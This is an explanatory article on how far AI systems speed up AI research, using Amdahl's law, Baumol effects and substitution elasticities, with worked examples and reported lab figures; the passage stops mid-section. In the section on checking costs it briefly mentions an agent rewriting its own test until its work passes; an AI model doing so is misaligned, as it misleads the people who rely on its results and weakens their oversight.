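# Partly automated AI research: how much it speeds progress and where human work limits it

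## What it means to automate part of AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes inventing training methods, collecting training data, writing the software that trains models, and testing the results. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually called labs, do much of this work on the most advanced systems. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. Now large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, which can also write and run programs) write most of the code at these companies, run many of the experiments and sometimes suggest the next one, while people do the rest.

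Automating part of AI research means handing some of its tasks to AI systems. Unlike most other work a company might automate, AI research produces better AI systems, which can then take on more of the research. The pace of AI progress therefore depends partly on how much of the work AI already does and how much still requires people. That share needs careful definition, because a claim like "AI does 80% of our research" can mean several different things.

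### The tasks in one project

Suppose a team suspects that a language model would get better at mathematics if they replaced some of the web pages in its training data with worked solutions written by another model.

The team first chooses a question, because it has dozens of ideas and only enough chips to test a few. It then designs the experiments, deciding how many small models to train, what to keep the same between them and which tests to give them afterwards. Someone writes the code that produces the worked solutions, throws out the wrong ones and feeds the rest into training. Someone also has to launch the training on a cluster of chips, watch for crashes and restart whatever fails. To analyse the results, the team turns logs into charts and compares scores.

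Judging the results is a different skill. A gain of two points may be noise, may come from test questions that leaked into the training data, or may vanish in larger models. Finally, someone with authority over the budget decides which changes go into the next big training run, where a mistake can waste months.

Other lists divide the work slightly differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the tasks by job title. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate chips. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments and build datasets. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering from research in much the same way. Toner and colleagues also cite a small qualitative study whose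 categories include communicating with colleagues and studying other people's work, which the seven tasks above leave out. They found little data on how the work is actually divided, so any table of hours is partly guesswork.

### Three ways to count the automated share

The table below is an invented example in which AI can write the code and run the jobs. Without AI, the whole project would take skilled people 100 hours.

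| Task | Hours for a person without AI | Who does it now | Lines of code merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 8 | People | 0 |
| Designing the experiments | 12 | People | 300 |
| Writing code | 40 | AI | 5,700 |
| Running jobs | 15 | AI | 0 |
| Analysing results | 15 | People | 0 |
| Judging the results | 6 | People | 0 |
| Deciding what to scale up | 4 | People | 0 |

AI does two of the seven types of task, or 29%. It does 55% of the work measured by hours, and 95% measured by lines of code merged, meaning accepted into the lab's shared codebase. People wrote the other 300 lines, a scoring script, while designing the experiments. The lab could correctly publish any of these three figures.

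The counts also respond differently to the same change. If AI takes over the analysis as well, the count by task type rises to 43% and the count by hours to 70%, but the count by code stays at 95% because the analysis adds nothing to the codebase. If "judging the results" is instead split into two entries, checking for noise and checking for leaked test questions, the count by task type drops from 29% to 25%, even though the lab's work is the same.

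The pace of research depends on how much human labour AI can free, and the count by hours comes closest to measuring this. The *automated share*, α, is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, weighted by the human working time they would need. In the invented project, α is 0.55 and the *human share*, 1 − α, is 0.45.

The weights in α have to come from the work that people would actually have done without AI. Once AI writes the code, the team's timesheets no longer show any coding, so a lab that calculates α from its current timesheets will miss the work that AI took over. The opposite mistake is to count everything AI produces at the hours a person would have spent on it. Toner and colleagues mention an employee of a frontier company who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings where a model learns by trial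 and error. He could never have built that many himself. Suppose AI added extra work of this kind to the invented project, and that it would have taken a person 900 hours. Counted this way, the automated share would jump from 55% to about 96%, but people would still have the same 45 hours of work to do.

Real figures from a single lab differ in the same way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) cites two from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026, but in August it completed 26% of R&D work with only high-level human supervision. The second figure was 1% in March, so the gap was probably wider in May.

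Another measure is the share of hours worked by AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents (AI systems that carry out a job over many steps) were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, which would make AI's share about 86%. But in an hour an agent may do a day of human work or spend twenty minutes making no progress, so the ratio is a poor guide to α.

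The line between tasks that AI does and tasks that it helps with is also unclear. If an agent writes a program and a person reads every line, the person's work has changed from writing code to reviewing it. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect human effort to shift towards checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. They propose that labs track more than a dozen indicators, including how researchers use their time and how spending is divided between people and machines, because each indicator is misleading on its own.

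### Four speeds that people confuse

Claims that AI makes research "five times faster" suffer from a similar vagueness, because they can refer to any of four quantities.

The *task speed-up*, S, is how many times faster a task is done when automated than when a person does it. Toner and colleagues quote a published example from Anthropic, whose security engineers used to spend 10 to 15 minutes tracing a problem through the code by hand and now resolve such problems three times as quickly.

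The *research labour uplift* is how many times as many human researchers a lab would need to get the same research labour without AI. A large speed-up on some tasks can produce only a small uplift, because those tasks may be a minor part of the job or because AI may mostly speed up work of little value. To account for the second possibility, the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) ran a survey that asked separately about the speed and the value AI added to people's work. In a note on uplift at Anthropic, METR (2026) considers code that AI produces more than 20 times faster but that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. At 5%, 20 times as much code is worth only as much as what the researcher produced before.

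*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes uplift that makes every employee four times faster from uplift equivalent to employing four times as many people. The first is worth much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that ten people cannot do ten times the work of one, and compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Estimates of speed-up would be higher if converted into headcount, and a large enough speed-up might be impossible to match by hiring.

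Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model reported a productivity uplift of about four times, and Redwood Research complained that outsiders could not tell which quantity the figure described. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the model's help was equivalent to staff working about 1.55 times as fast.

*Research capacity*, written R, is the total effective research labour from people and AI together, measured in human researchers. Uplift is a ratio, so a small lab with a large uplift can still have a small capacity. For example, 50 researchers with a tenfold uplift supply the labour of 500, half the capacity of a lab with 1,000 researchers and no AI.

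The *overall progress speed-up* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before AI did much of the research. It can stay low even when capacity is high, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and because some progress comes from training models on more chips, which extra researchers don't speed up. Redwood Research estimates that staff working four times faster would make AI progress about 1.75 times faster. The constants behind that estimate are rough, but few people who have modelled the question expect the two speed-ups to be equal.

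### The feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, wrote that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion", because it could design better machines than people can. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described automated research as leading to "asymptotically recursive" improvement. Good had a single machine in mind, but Drexler's *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes AI gradually taking over research tasks, from reviewing the literature to designing experiments.

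Chan, Winter and colleagues break the modern version of the loop into two steps. AI systems that are good at research add to the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems. The loop can run through chips or through software. Most of the argument is about software, because a lab can use a better model in its own research almost as soon as the model finishes training, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

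Several things slow the loop down. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and additional researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. Experiments need chips and data, and a training run can last three months or more no matter how capable the researchers and programs are. Some tasks may resist automation entirely, so people would still have to do them.

Under partial automation, α is below 1 and only people can do some of the tasks. A lab can buy more chips and run more copies of its AI, but those tasks still move at the speed of the staff. Under full automation, α equals 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes such systems as handling the whole development cycle, from posing research questions to building and refining new AI systems. The workforce then grows with chips and software alone. Chan, Winter and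 colleagues calculate that if AI matched expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one frontier developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

Going from 95% to 100% automation might therefore matter more than going from 50% to 95%. People who study the subject disagree about this, and Toner and colleagues found that they talked past each other at the Georgetown workshop because they pictured the process differently. In one picture, AI takes over more and more tasks, each remaining obstacle is overcome faster than the last, and the productivity boost grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold. In a more pessimistic version, automation rises in the same way, but each round of research adds too little new capability to keep productivity climbing, and progress levels off.

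Others at the workshop expected the tasks that AI cannot do to limit the overall pace of research, so that progress would stay at a manageable speed even with very heavy automation. Alternatively, the list of tasks might keep growing, because each advance turns out to need some new contribution that AI cannot yet make. A lab could then automate nearly all of this year's tasks and still have its people just as busy with new ones next year.

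It will be hard to decide between these views from early data. Suppose a lab reports that α, the automated share of tasks, has reached 0.8 while progress has sped up only a little. Someone who expects an explosion can answer that the remaining tasks will soon be automated and that progress will accelerate then. A sceptic can answer that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that the rest are different in kind. Both would have expected this result. They disagree about whether progress will speed up smoothly as α rises further or stay modest until the last human tasks are automated.

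## Amdahl's law: the limit set by work still done at human speed

The case for expecting only modest gains until no human tasks remain comes from computer design. In the 1960s many engineers expected the next big advance to come from connecting many processors and dividing each problem among them. Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, thought they were overlooking work that processors could not share. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went to what he called data management housekeeping, a fraction that had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping appeared to be sequential, meaning that each step had to wait for the one before. Engineers might halve it on a machine dedicated to one purpose, but probably could not cut it to a third. Even if extra processors did everything else instantly, the machine would then run only five to seven times faster.

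Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) gives the formula now called Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the work is sequential, no number of processors can speed up the whole by more than a factor of 1/s.

In AI research, the tasks that only people can do take the place of the sequential instructions. Consider a body of research that would take people one unit of time. The human share still takes 1 − α. AI does the automated share S times faster, so that part takes α/S. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

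speed-up = 1 / ((1 − α) + α/S)

As S grows, α/S shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − α). In the previous section's invented project, α was 0.55. With AI ten times as fast as a person, the 100 hours become 45 + 5.5 = 50.5, so the research goes about twice as fast. With infinitely fast AI, it goes 2.2 times as fast. The table gives the speed-up for larger values of α.

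| Automated share (α) | S = 10 | S = 100 | S unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A lab that automates the first half of its research can at most double its speed, while going from 90% to 95% automation raises the maximum speedup from 10x to 20x. Halving the share of work done by humans doubles the maximum speedup, so a percentage point of automation raises it far more when most of the work is already automated than at the start.

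Faster AI also helps very little while people still do much of the work. At α = 50%, making the AI ten times faster (from S = 10 to S = 100) raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 2.0. At 99%, the same improvement raises it from 9.2 to 50. Amdahl similarly argued that effort spent on parallel speed in computers is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

People in other fields have used the same arithmetic to question claims about AI. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) gives the example of an AI that does a fifth of the work of chip design 20 times faster, which makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that AI could address 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, allowing a tenfold speed-up, but only 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, allowing a 1.4-fold speed-up.

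### The cost of checking

So far the formula leaves out any time people spend on automated tasks. Suppose a lab has automated 90% of its research, and reviewing each automated task takes people a tenth of the time they once spent doing it. People still spend 10% of the original time on tasks that AI cannot do, and review adds another 9%. The total of 19% lowers the maximum speedup from 10 times to 5.3 times.

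If reviewing the AI's work takes a fraction v of the time people used to spend doing that work, the maximum speed-up becomes 1 / ((1 − α) + αv). When v is a tenth, review has the same effect as using an AI that is only ten times faster than people, so the S = 10 column of the table also gives the maximum speed-ups for this case. Even with full automation, the lab could go no more than ten times faster. To reach a fivefold speed-up, it would have to automate 89% of the work, up from 80% without review.

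The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, and that the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) counts specifying what is wanted, breaking the job into pieces and correcting mistakes as human work, in addition to reading the AI's output. Each of these grows in proportion to the size of the job, so a better agent lowers the human effort per task, but twice as much work still takes twice as much effort. In one simulation, the agent needed instructions for only 10% of its decisions, but total human effort was about 0.38 units per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a single decision. Instructions accounted for 0.10, checking for 0.05 and correcting errors for 0.23. Liang chose these settings for illustration,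 so the exact split means little, but a lab that budgets only for giving instructions could badly underestimate the human time still needed.

Checking takes almost no human time when a machine can do it reliably, for instance by running tests on a program or verifying a formal proof. Much of AI research has no such test. For example, no program can settle whether a two-point gain on a benchmark will survive in a much larger model. Labs can ask a second AI to review the first, but Wang notes that different agents may share training data and misread the specification in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang also warns about an agent that rewrites its own test until its work passes.

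A lab can raise the limit on its speedup by checking less work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which creates steady pressure to deploy unverified work and let hidden risks build up. In a research lab, an unnoticed bug may end up in a large training run and cost far more than the review would have. Wang also describes a more direct harm, in which agents produce more candidate designs than engineers can inspect and the number of accepted changes falls.

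### Where research departs from the formula

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but research may not fit it. The formula assumes that the total amount of work is fixed, that each kind of task makes up a constant share of it, and that tasks are done one after another. It also assumes that people spend as long on each remaining task as they did before.

Real tasks overlap, and Wang notes that the time a project takes depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. Speeding up a step outside that chain does not finish the project any sooner. This is one reason shares of working hours can differ widely from shares of calendar time.

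Suppose one person does the example project's 100 hours of work in two and a half weeks, and the team spends another five weeks waiting for training runs, for a total of seven and a half weeks. If AI instantly does its 55 hours of the work, the human work shrinks to a little over a week, but the runs still take five. The project then goes only 1.2 times as fast, compared with 2.2 times when the formula was applied to working hours alone.

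The person can work on a second project while waiting, if there are chips for it, and so may still finish about 2.2 times as many projects a year. That helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Automating coding can also speed up a project by more than coding's share of the working hours suggests. If every project waits for the one engineer who knows the training code, coding may take 40% of the hours but most of the calendar time. Chan, Winter and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far time-intensive processes could hold back AI research, so nobody can yet say which case is typical.

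The proportions of the work also shift. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR pointed out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the proportions had stayed constant, Anthropic would also be doing eight times as much of everything else, so the mix of work has evidently changed.

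Such a change can raise or lower the ceiling. If plentiful code lets the team in the invented project automate some of its charts and comparisons, the 45 human hours per project might fall to 35, and the ceiling would rise from 2.2 to 2.9. If the extra code instead produces more results for people to interpret, the 45 hours might grow to 60, and the ceiling would drop to 1.7.

The formula assumes that a team finishes its 45 hours and starts the next project, but the team could instead put some of the saved time into designing better experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models staff who move to the remaining tasks and finds a higher ceiling than Amdahl's 1/(1 − α). The two ceilings are equal only when more of one kind of work cannot make up at all for less of another.

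Gustafson made the best-known objection to Amdahl's law, which was to its assumption that the amount of work is fixed. At Sandia National Laboratories, where he worked, engineers ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, so by the formula the machine should have been roughly 110 to 200 times as fast as a single processor. Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

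Given a bigger machine, the engineers ran a more detailed simulation in about the same time, rather than the same simulation faster. The parallel part of the work grew with the number of processors, while loading the program and other sequential steps took as long as before. Gustafson therefore measured how long one processor would have needed for the larger problem.

Suppose a research team spends half its week on its own tasks and the other half waiting for an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person. By Gustafson's method, the team does 50.5 times as much work as it could have done alone. The AI does 99% of that total, and Amdahl's formula with α = 99% also gives a speedup of about 50. The two formulas agree when α includes the extra work. Whether it should include that work is the same question raised by the thousand training environments that no employee would have built by hand.

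A finer simulation was useful at Sandia, but a hundred times as much code is probably worth much less than a hundred times as much research. Liang similarly argues that Gustafson's approach suits agents that take on more routine problems in the same time, and does not speed up work at the frontier of knowledge. Some parts of AI research, such as trying thousands of variations on a training method, may benefit from sheer quantity, but they also need the most chips.

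### Was AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law?

In April 2025 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, with several co-authors, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. The numbers behind its final stage come from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*. They estimate how much faster AI would make software progress at four milestones:

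| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best engineers | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far better research than any person | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

At the first two milestones, the AI must also work 30 times faster than the best person, and the company must run 30 copies of it for each of its researchers. If people alone did the research, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median guesses for the three gaps between milestones are 4, 19 and 95 years. If AI did it, their median for all three gaps combined is about one year.

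The software engineer Steve Newman objected in the post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that AI research involves much more than running experiments. People also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test models for safety, and he argued that some of these activities will inevitably be harder to automate than others. Speed-ups in the thousands require AI to accelerate practically all of them. Under Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if at most 0.05% of the original work is still done at human speed, or about one hour in a working year.

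Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI that can't help implement experiments, which takes half of researchers' time, but chooses experiments far better than people do. Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at two, but progress could still more than double because the lab would learn more from each experiment.

This is a fair point, because the formula limits only how fast a lab gets through a given set of experiments, not how much each one is worth. But their evidence that the choice of experiments matters so much is thin. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people rather than its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. Newman replied that choosing experiments is an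 advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late, so better choices cannot make up for the other bottlenecks early on.

Their estimate for the superhuman coder also relies on labs changing how they do research. They suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster. Amdahl's law gives that result if coding makes up 81% of the work, far more than the 40% in the invented project. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach five by assuming that labs will use the faster coding to run smaller experiments, waste fewer of them and concentrate their chips on one project at a time. They describe each of these gains as a guess. Newman later argued in the Second Thoughts essay *When Decades Become Days* that a fivefold speed-up would require automating much more than 80% of AI research, or an AI with better research judgement than the experts.

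The most effective reply to Newman's original post was a comment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher is defined as doing the whole job of the best human researcher, only faster, so no human work remains to slow it down. Newman had given an example in which AI helps little with 1% of the workload, which caps the speed-up at 100 times. Greenblatt answered that an AI merely as good as people at that 1%, but 30 times faster, would raise the cap to 3,000 times. He thought any limit on such a system would have to come from a shortage of chips, not from Amdahl's law applied to automation. Kokotajlo agreed, writing that "our analysis stands firm".

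Newman largely accepted this. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he explained that he had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, whereas the milestone covers nearly everything people do to improve models. He withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but added that he might expect the milestones to take longer to reach under the broader definition.

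Greenblatt's argument is correct, but it covers only what happens once such an AI exists. A lab has to build the first one while people still do some of the work, and Amdahl's law applies in full during that period. How long the period lasts depends on how unevenly AI improves. Lifland expects the gaps to close at about the same time, because coding projects that take months already demand the vague, hard-to-check judgement that other research needs. Newman remained doubtful about progress on "messy" tasks and thought even tiny obstacles would matter at a 2,000-fold speed-up.

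AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a December 2025 revision of the scenario's forecasts, moved the expected arrival of the superhuman coder back about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031, when run with Lifland's median settings. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model assumed that an AI halfway to that milestone would provide half the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.2 times for a final speed-up of five. By Amdahl's law, a lab that has automated 40% of its work, half of the 80% needed for a fivefold speed-up, can go at most 1.7 times faster.

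The old model's early gains came partly from a programming error and partly from an optimistic choice of curve. Lifland described a further mistake, unrelated to Amdahl's law, in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). The model had assumed that doubling research speed would double the pace of software progress indefinitely, even though improvements become harder to find.

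## Baumol effects: what changes when people move to the remaining tasks

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. But when AI takes over a lab's coding, the programmers move to designing experiments and checking results, so those tasks get more attention than before. Economists have studied this kind of shift since 1967, when William Baumol tried to explain why American cities kept running short of money.

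### Factories and horn quintets

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it barely rises. People buying an air conditioner don't care how many hours of labour went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting those hours. In teaching or live music, the labour is what people pay for. A half-hour horn quintet takes its five players a combined two and a half hours, and audiences wouldn't want them to play it in less.

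Workers can change jobs, so wages in the two sectors cannot keep diverging forever. As factories become more productive and their wages rise, the concert hall has to pay its players more for the same music. Baumol showed that the cost of the lagging sector's output relative to factory output then rises without limit.

The effect depends on whether people can do without a product that has become expensive. If they can, they buy less of it. Baumol gives the example of stately houses, which even the wealthy had mostly stopped building. If people keep buying the expensive product in the same proportion to everything else, more and more of the workforce has to move into the lagging sector, and growth of the whole economy slows towards zero, even though factories improve as fast as ever.

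Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half in factories and half in schools. Factory productivity rises by 10% a year until it has grown tenfold, while school productivity stays the same. To keep the two outputs in proportion, 91 of the workers must then be in schools. Total output has risen by a factor of 1.8 and can never more than double, and growth has fallen from 5% a year to below 1%. Amdahl's formula gives the same 1.8 for a lab that has automated half its work with AI ten times as fast as people, because both calculations fix the proportions of output and leave half the work at its old productivity.

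Coding in a lab is like factory work in Baumol's argument. As code gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people take up a growing share of each project's cost and increasingly determine how fast it moves. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applied Baumol's idea to AI and suggested that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

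Baumol thought that lagging activities, such as concerts, lag by their nature because the human labour is the product. Hardly any AI research is like that, since nobody values a training run for the hours people put into it. (Approving a risky decision may be an exception, if the point is that a person takes responsibility.) Most of a lab's lagging tasks lag because AI cannot do them yet. They may stop lagging, but until then they slow the lab's overall progress, as schools slow overall growth in Baumol's account.

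### How well one kind of work replaces another

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reduces the effect of AI on a research field to three features: the share of tasks AI does, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law includes the first two and fixes the third at its maximum.

Economists usually describe the strength of a bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which a buyer shifts the ratio between two things when their relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity is 0 for left and right shoes, because nobody wants extra left shoes, however cheap they are. It is very high for two brands of petrol, because a small discount sends most drivers to the cheaper one. Most pairs of goods fall in between. For example, when beef gets more expensive, a cook makes the stew with less beef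 and more beans, up to a point.

To combine many research tasks into one total, write r for the amount of work that goes into each task. The constant-elasticity formula is

R = [average of r^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1))

If a lab puts ten times as much work into half of its tasks and the same as before into the other half, the total doesn't rise at all at σ = 0. It grows to 2.1 times its original size at σ = 0.61, 3.2 times at σ = 1, and 5.5 times, the ordinary average of ten and one, at a very high σ.

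If the lab could put unlimited work into the first half of its tasks, the total would only triple at σ = 0.61, but it would be infinite at σ = 1 or above. Economists call tasks complements when σ is below 1. The choice of σ can decide a model's result before anyone looks at data. For example, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, calculates that automating just 13% of tasks could be enough for explosive growth, but notes that this figure assumes σ = 1, which rules out human bottlenecks.

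### Research capacity when people move

In the example above, people stayed with their half of the tasks. Tadepalli lets them move between tasks. A lab has L researchers and effective compute X, the labour its AI supplies, counted in human researchers. AI can work only on the automated share α of tasks, people can work on any task, and the lab assigns both to get the most research done.

As long as every automated task gets more work than every human task, the lab has no reason to put people on the automated ones. All the staff crowd into the remaining tasks, each of which gets L/(1 − α), while each automated task gets X/α. Putting these into the constant-elasticity formula gives the research capacity:

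R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds until α reaches X/(L + X). Beyond that point, AI alone would do less work on each automated task than people do on each remaining task. The lab therefore moves some people back to automated tasks until every task gets the same amount of work, and capacity is L + X. A lab whose AI supplies nine times the labour of its staff reaches that point at α = 90%, with a capacity of 10 L. Automating more tasks would then not increase capacity unless the lab got more chips or more efficient AI.

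The formula also gives the most research that a given number of people can support. When σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, so the first term shrinks to nothing as X grows. The second term is what remains, and it simplifies to the human ceiling:

maximum R = L (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0 the exponent is −1 and the ceiling is L/(1 − α), the same as in Amdahl's law. At α = 90%, the ceiling is ten times the research the staff could do alone. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the exponent is about −2.56 and the ceiling for the same α is about 370 times.

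Moving people to the remaining tasks accounts for only a factor of ten in the 370-fold gain. If AI labour were unlimited and nobody moved, σ = 0.61 would already give a 37-fold gain, because abundant output on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce output on the rest. Moving all the staff onto the last tenth of the work puts ten times as many people on each remaining task, which multiplies the gain by ten. At σ = 0, unlimited AI would produce no gain if people stayed where they were. Amdahl's ceiling therefore already includes the effect of moving people, and any gain above it comes from substitution between tasks.

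A real lab doesn't have unlimited AI labour, so the last column of the table gives figures for a lab with 100 times as much AI labour as human labour. All figures are multiples of L.

| Automated share (α) | Human ceiling, σ = 0 | Human ceiling, σ = 0.61 | Capacity with X = 100 L, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 | 68 |
| 99% | 100 | 134,000 | 101 |

At 50% automation, the lab is close to its ceiling, and even unlimited AI labour would raise its capacity by only about 8%. At 90%, extra AI labour raises capacity a great deal. At 99%, the ceiling is so high that it no longer matters, and capacity is just the sum of staff and AI labour. As automation rises, the scarce input changes from people to AI, so a lab that gains little from buying more AI labour today could gain a lot from it a few years later, even if σ stays the same.

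These figures are probably optimistic in one respect, because Tadepalli's formula assumes that every researcher is equally good at every task and counts ten people on a task as ten times the work of one. He allows for duplicated effort separately, when he converts capacity into progress, but not for differences in skill. Someone who has spent ten years optimising training code may be a mediocre judge of which idea to scale up, so staff who move to the remaining tasks may add less there than the formula predicts, at least until they learn the job.

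### Weak links in the American economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the same kind of model to estimate how much automation contributed to past economic growth. The model has a fixed list of essential tasks, or "weak links," whose output limits total output, and it combines them at σ = 0.3. Firms do each task with either people or machines, and automate it once machines become cheaper.

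In this model, switching a task from a worker to a machine brings no immediate gain, because at that moment the two cost the same. The gain comes over the following years, as machines keep improving and people improve very little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business between 1950 and 2023, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

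The automated share of tasks meanwhile rose from 33% in 1950 to 81%, so firms had handed machines about seven in ten of the tasks that people did in 1950. Yet growth hardly changed pace. Total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines do not explain, averaged only 1.2% a year.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the old ones. The economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, compared with the actual 42%, because machines would have kept improving at the same third of tasks while the other tasks soon limited output. For a lab, this suggests that making AI faster at what it already does brings smaller and smaller gains, and that most of the lasting gain comes from automating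 more tasks.

The 87% is shaky, however. Nobody had records of which tasks firms had automated in which decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to list the essential tasks and judge each one. If the true rate of automation were half the reported rate, the estimated advantage of machines would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The loss also depends on the choice of σ. It is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, and a loss of 134% would mean that productivity fell.

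To show how much weak links can limit output, they also imagine AI doing all cognitive work infinitely well. They put such work at a third of the economy, so at σ = 0.3 total output would rise by only 18%, not counting any gain from displaced workers moving to other jobs.

In their projections, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075 if machines keep improving at the historical rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, provided that machines eventually do every task. If people always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves are assumed to improve.

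In the slower case, an economy that eventually automates every task looks the same for the next 75 years as one that always needs people for 3% of tasks.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI company leaders to how seriously each side takes weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) responds to a talk by Charles Jones. Bayesian Investor accepts much of the talk but expects automation to happen much sooner, and partly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

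The argument for *permanent* weak links is weaker for an AI lab than for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, and AI research has no tasks like these. Temporary weak links would still hold a lab back in the same way.

### What is σ for AI research?

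Tadepalli states that no estimate exists of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The values in use come from studies of how whole economies or industries combine capital (machines, buildings and software) with labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies that puts the average elasticity at 0.3, and individual papers with values between 0.4 and 0.7. They use 0.3 for σ because the measured elasticity should be an upper bound. When wages rise, firms also hand more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are.

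Their more unusual evidence comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and computers are everywhere. Yet the share of national income paid to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The Baumol effect implies such a decline when σ is below 1, because the value of each unit of computing then falls faster than the quantity grows.

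People who model AI-driven growth have mostly chosen higher values. Tadepalli lists 0.5 for Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 0.61 for the research institute Epoch AI and 0.67 for Tom Davidson. Epoch AI's range goes up to 0.83. The next table shows how the choice affects a lab at 90% automation, again in multiples of L.

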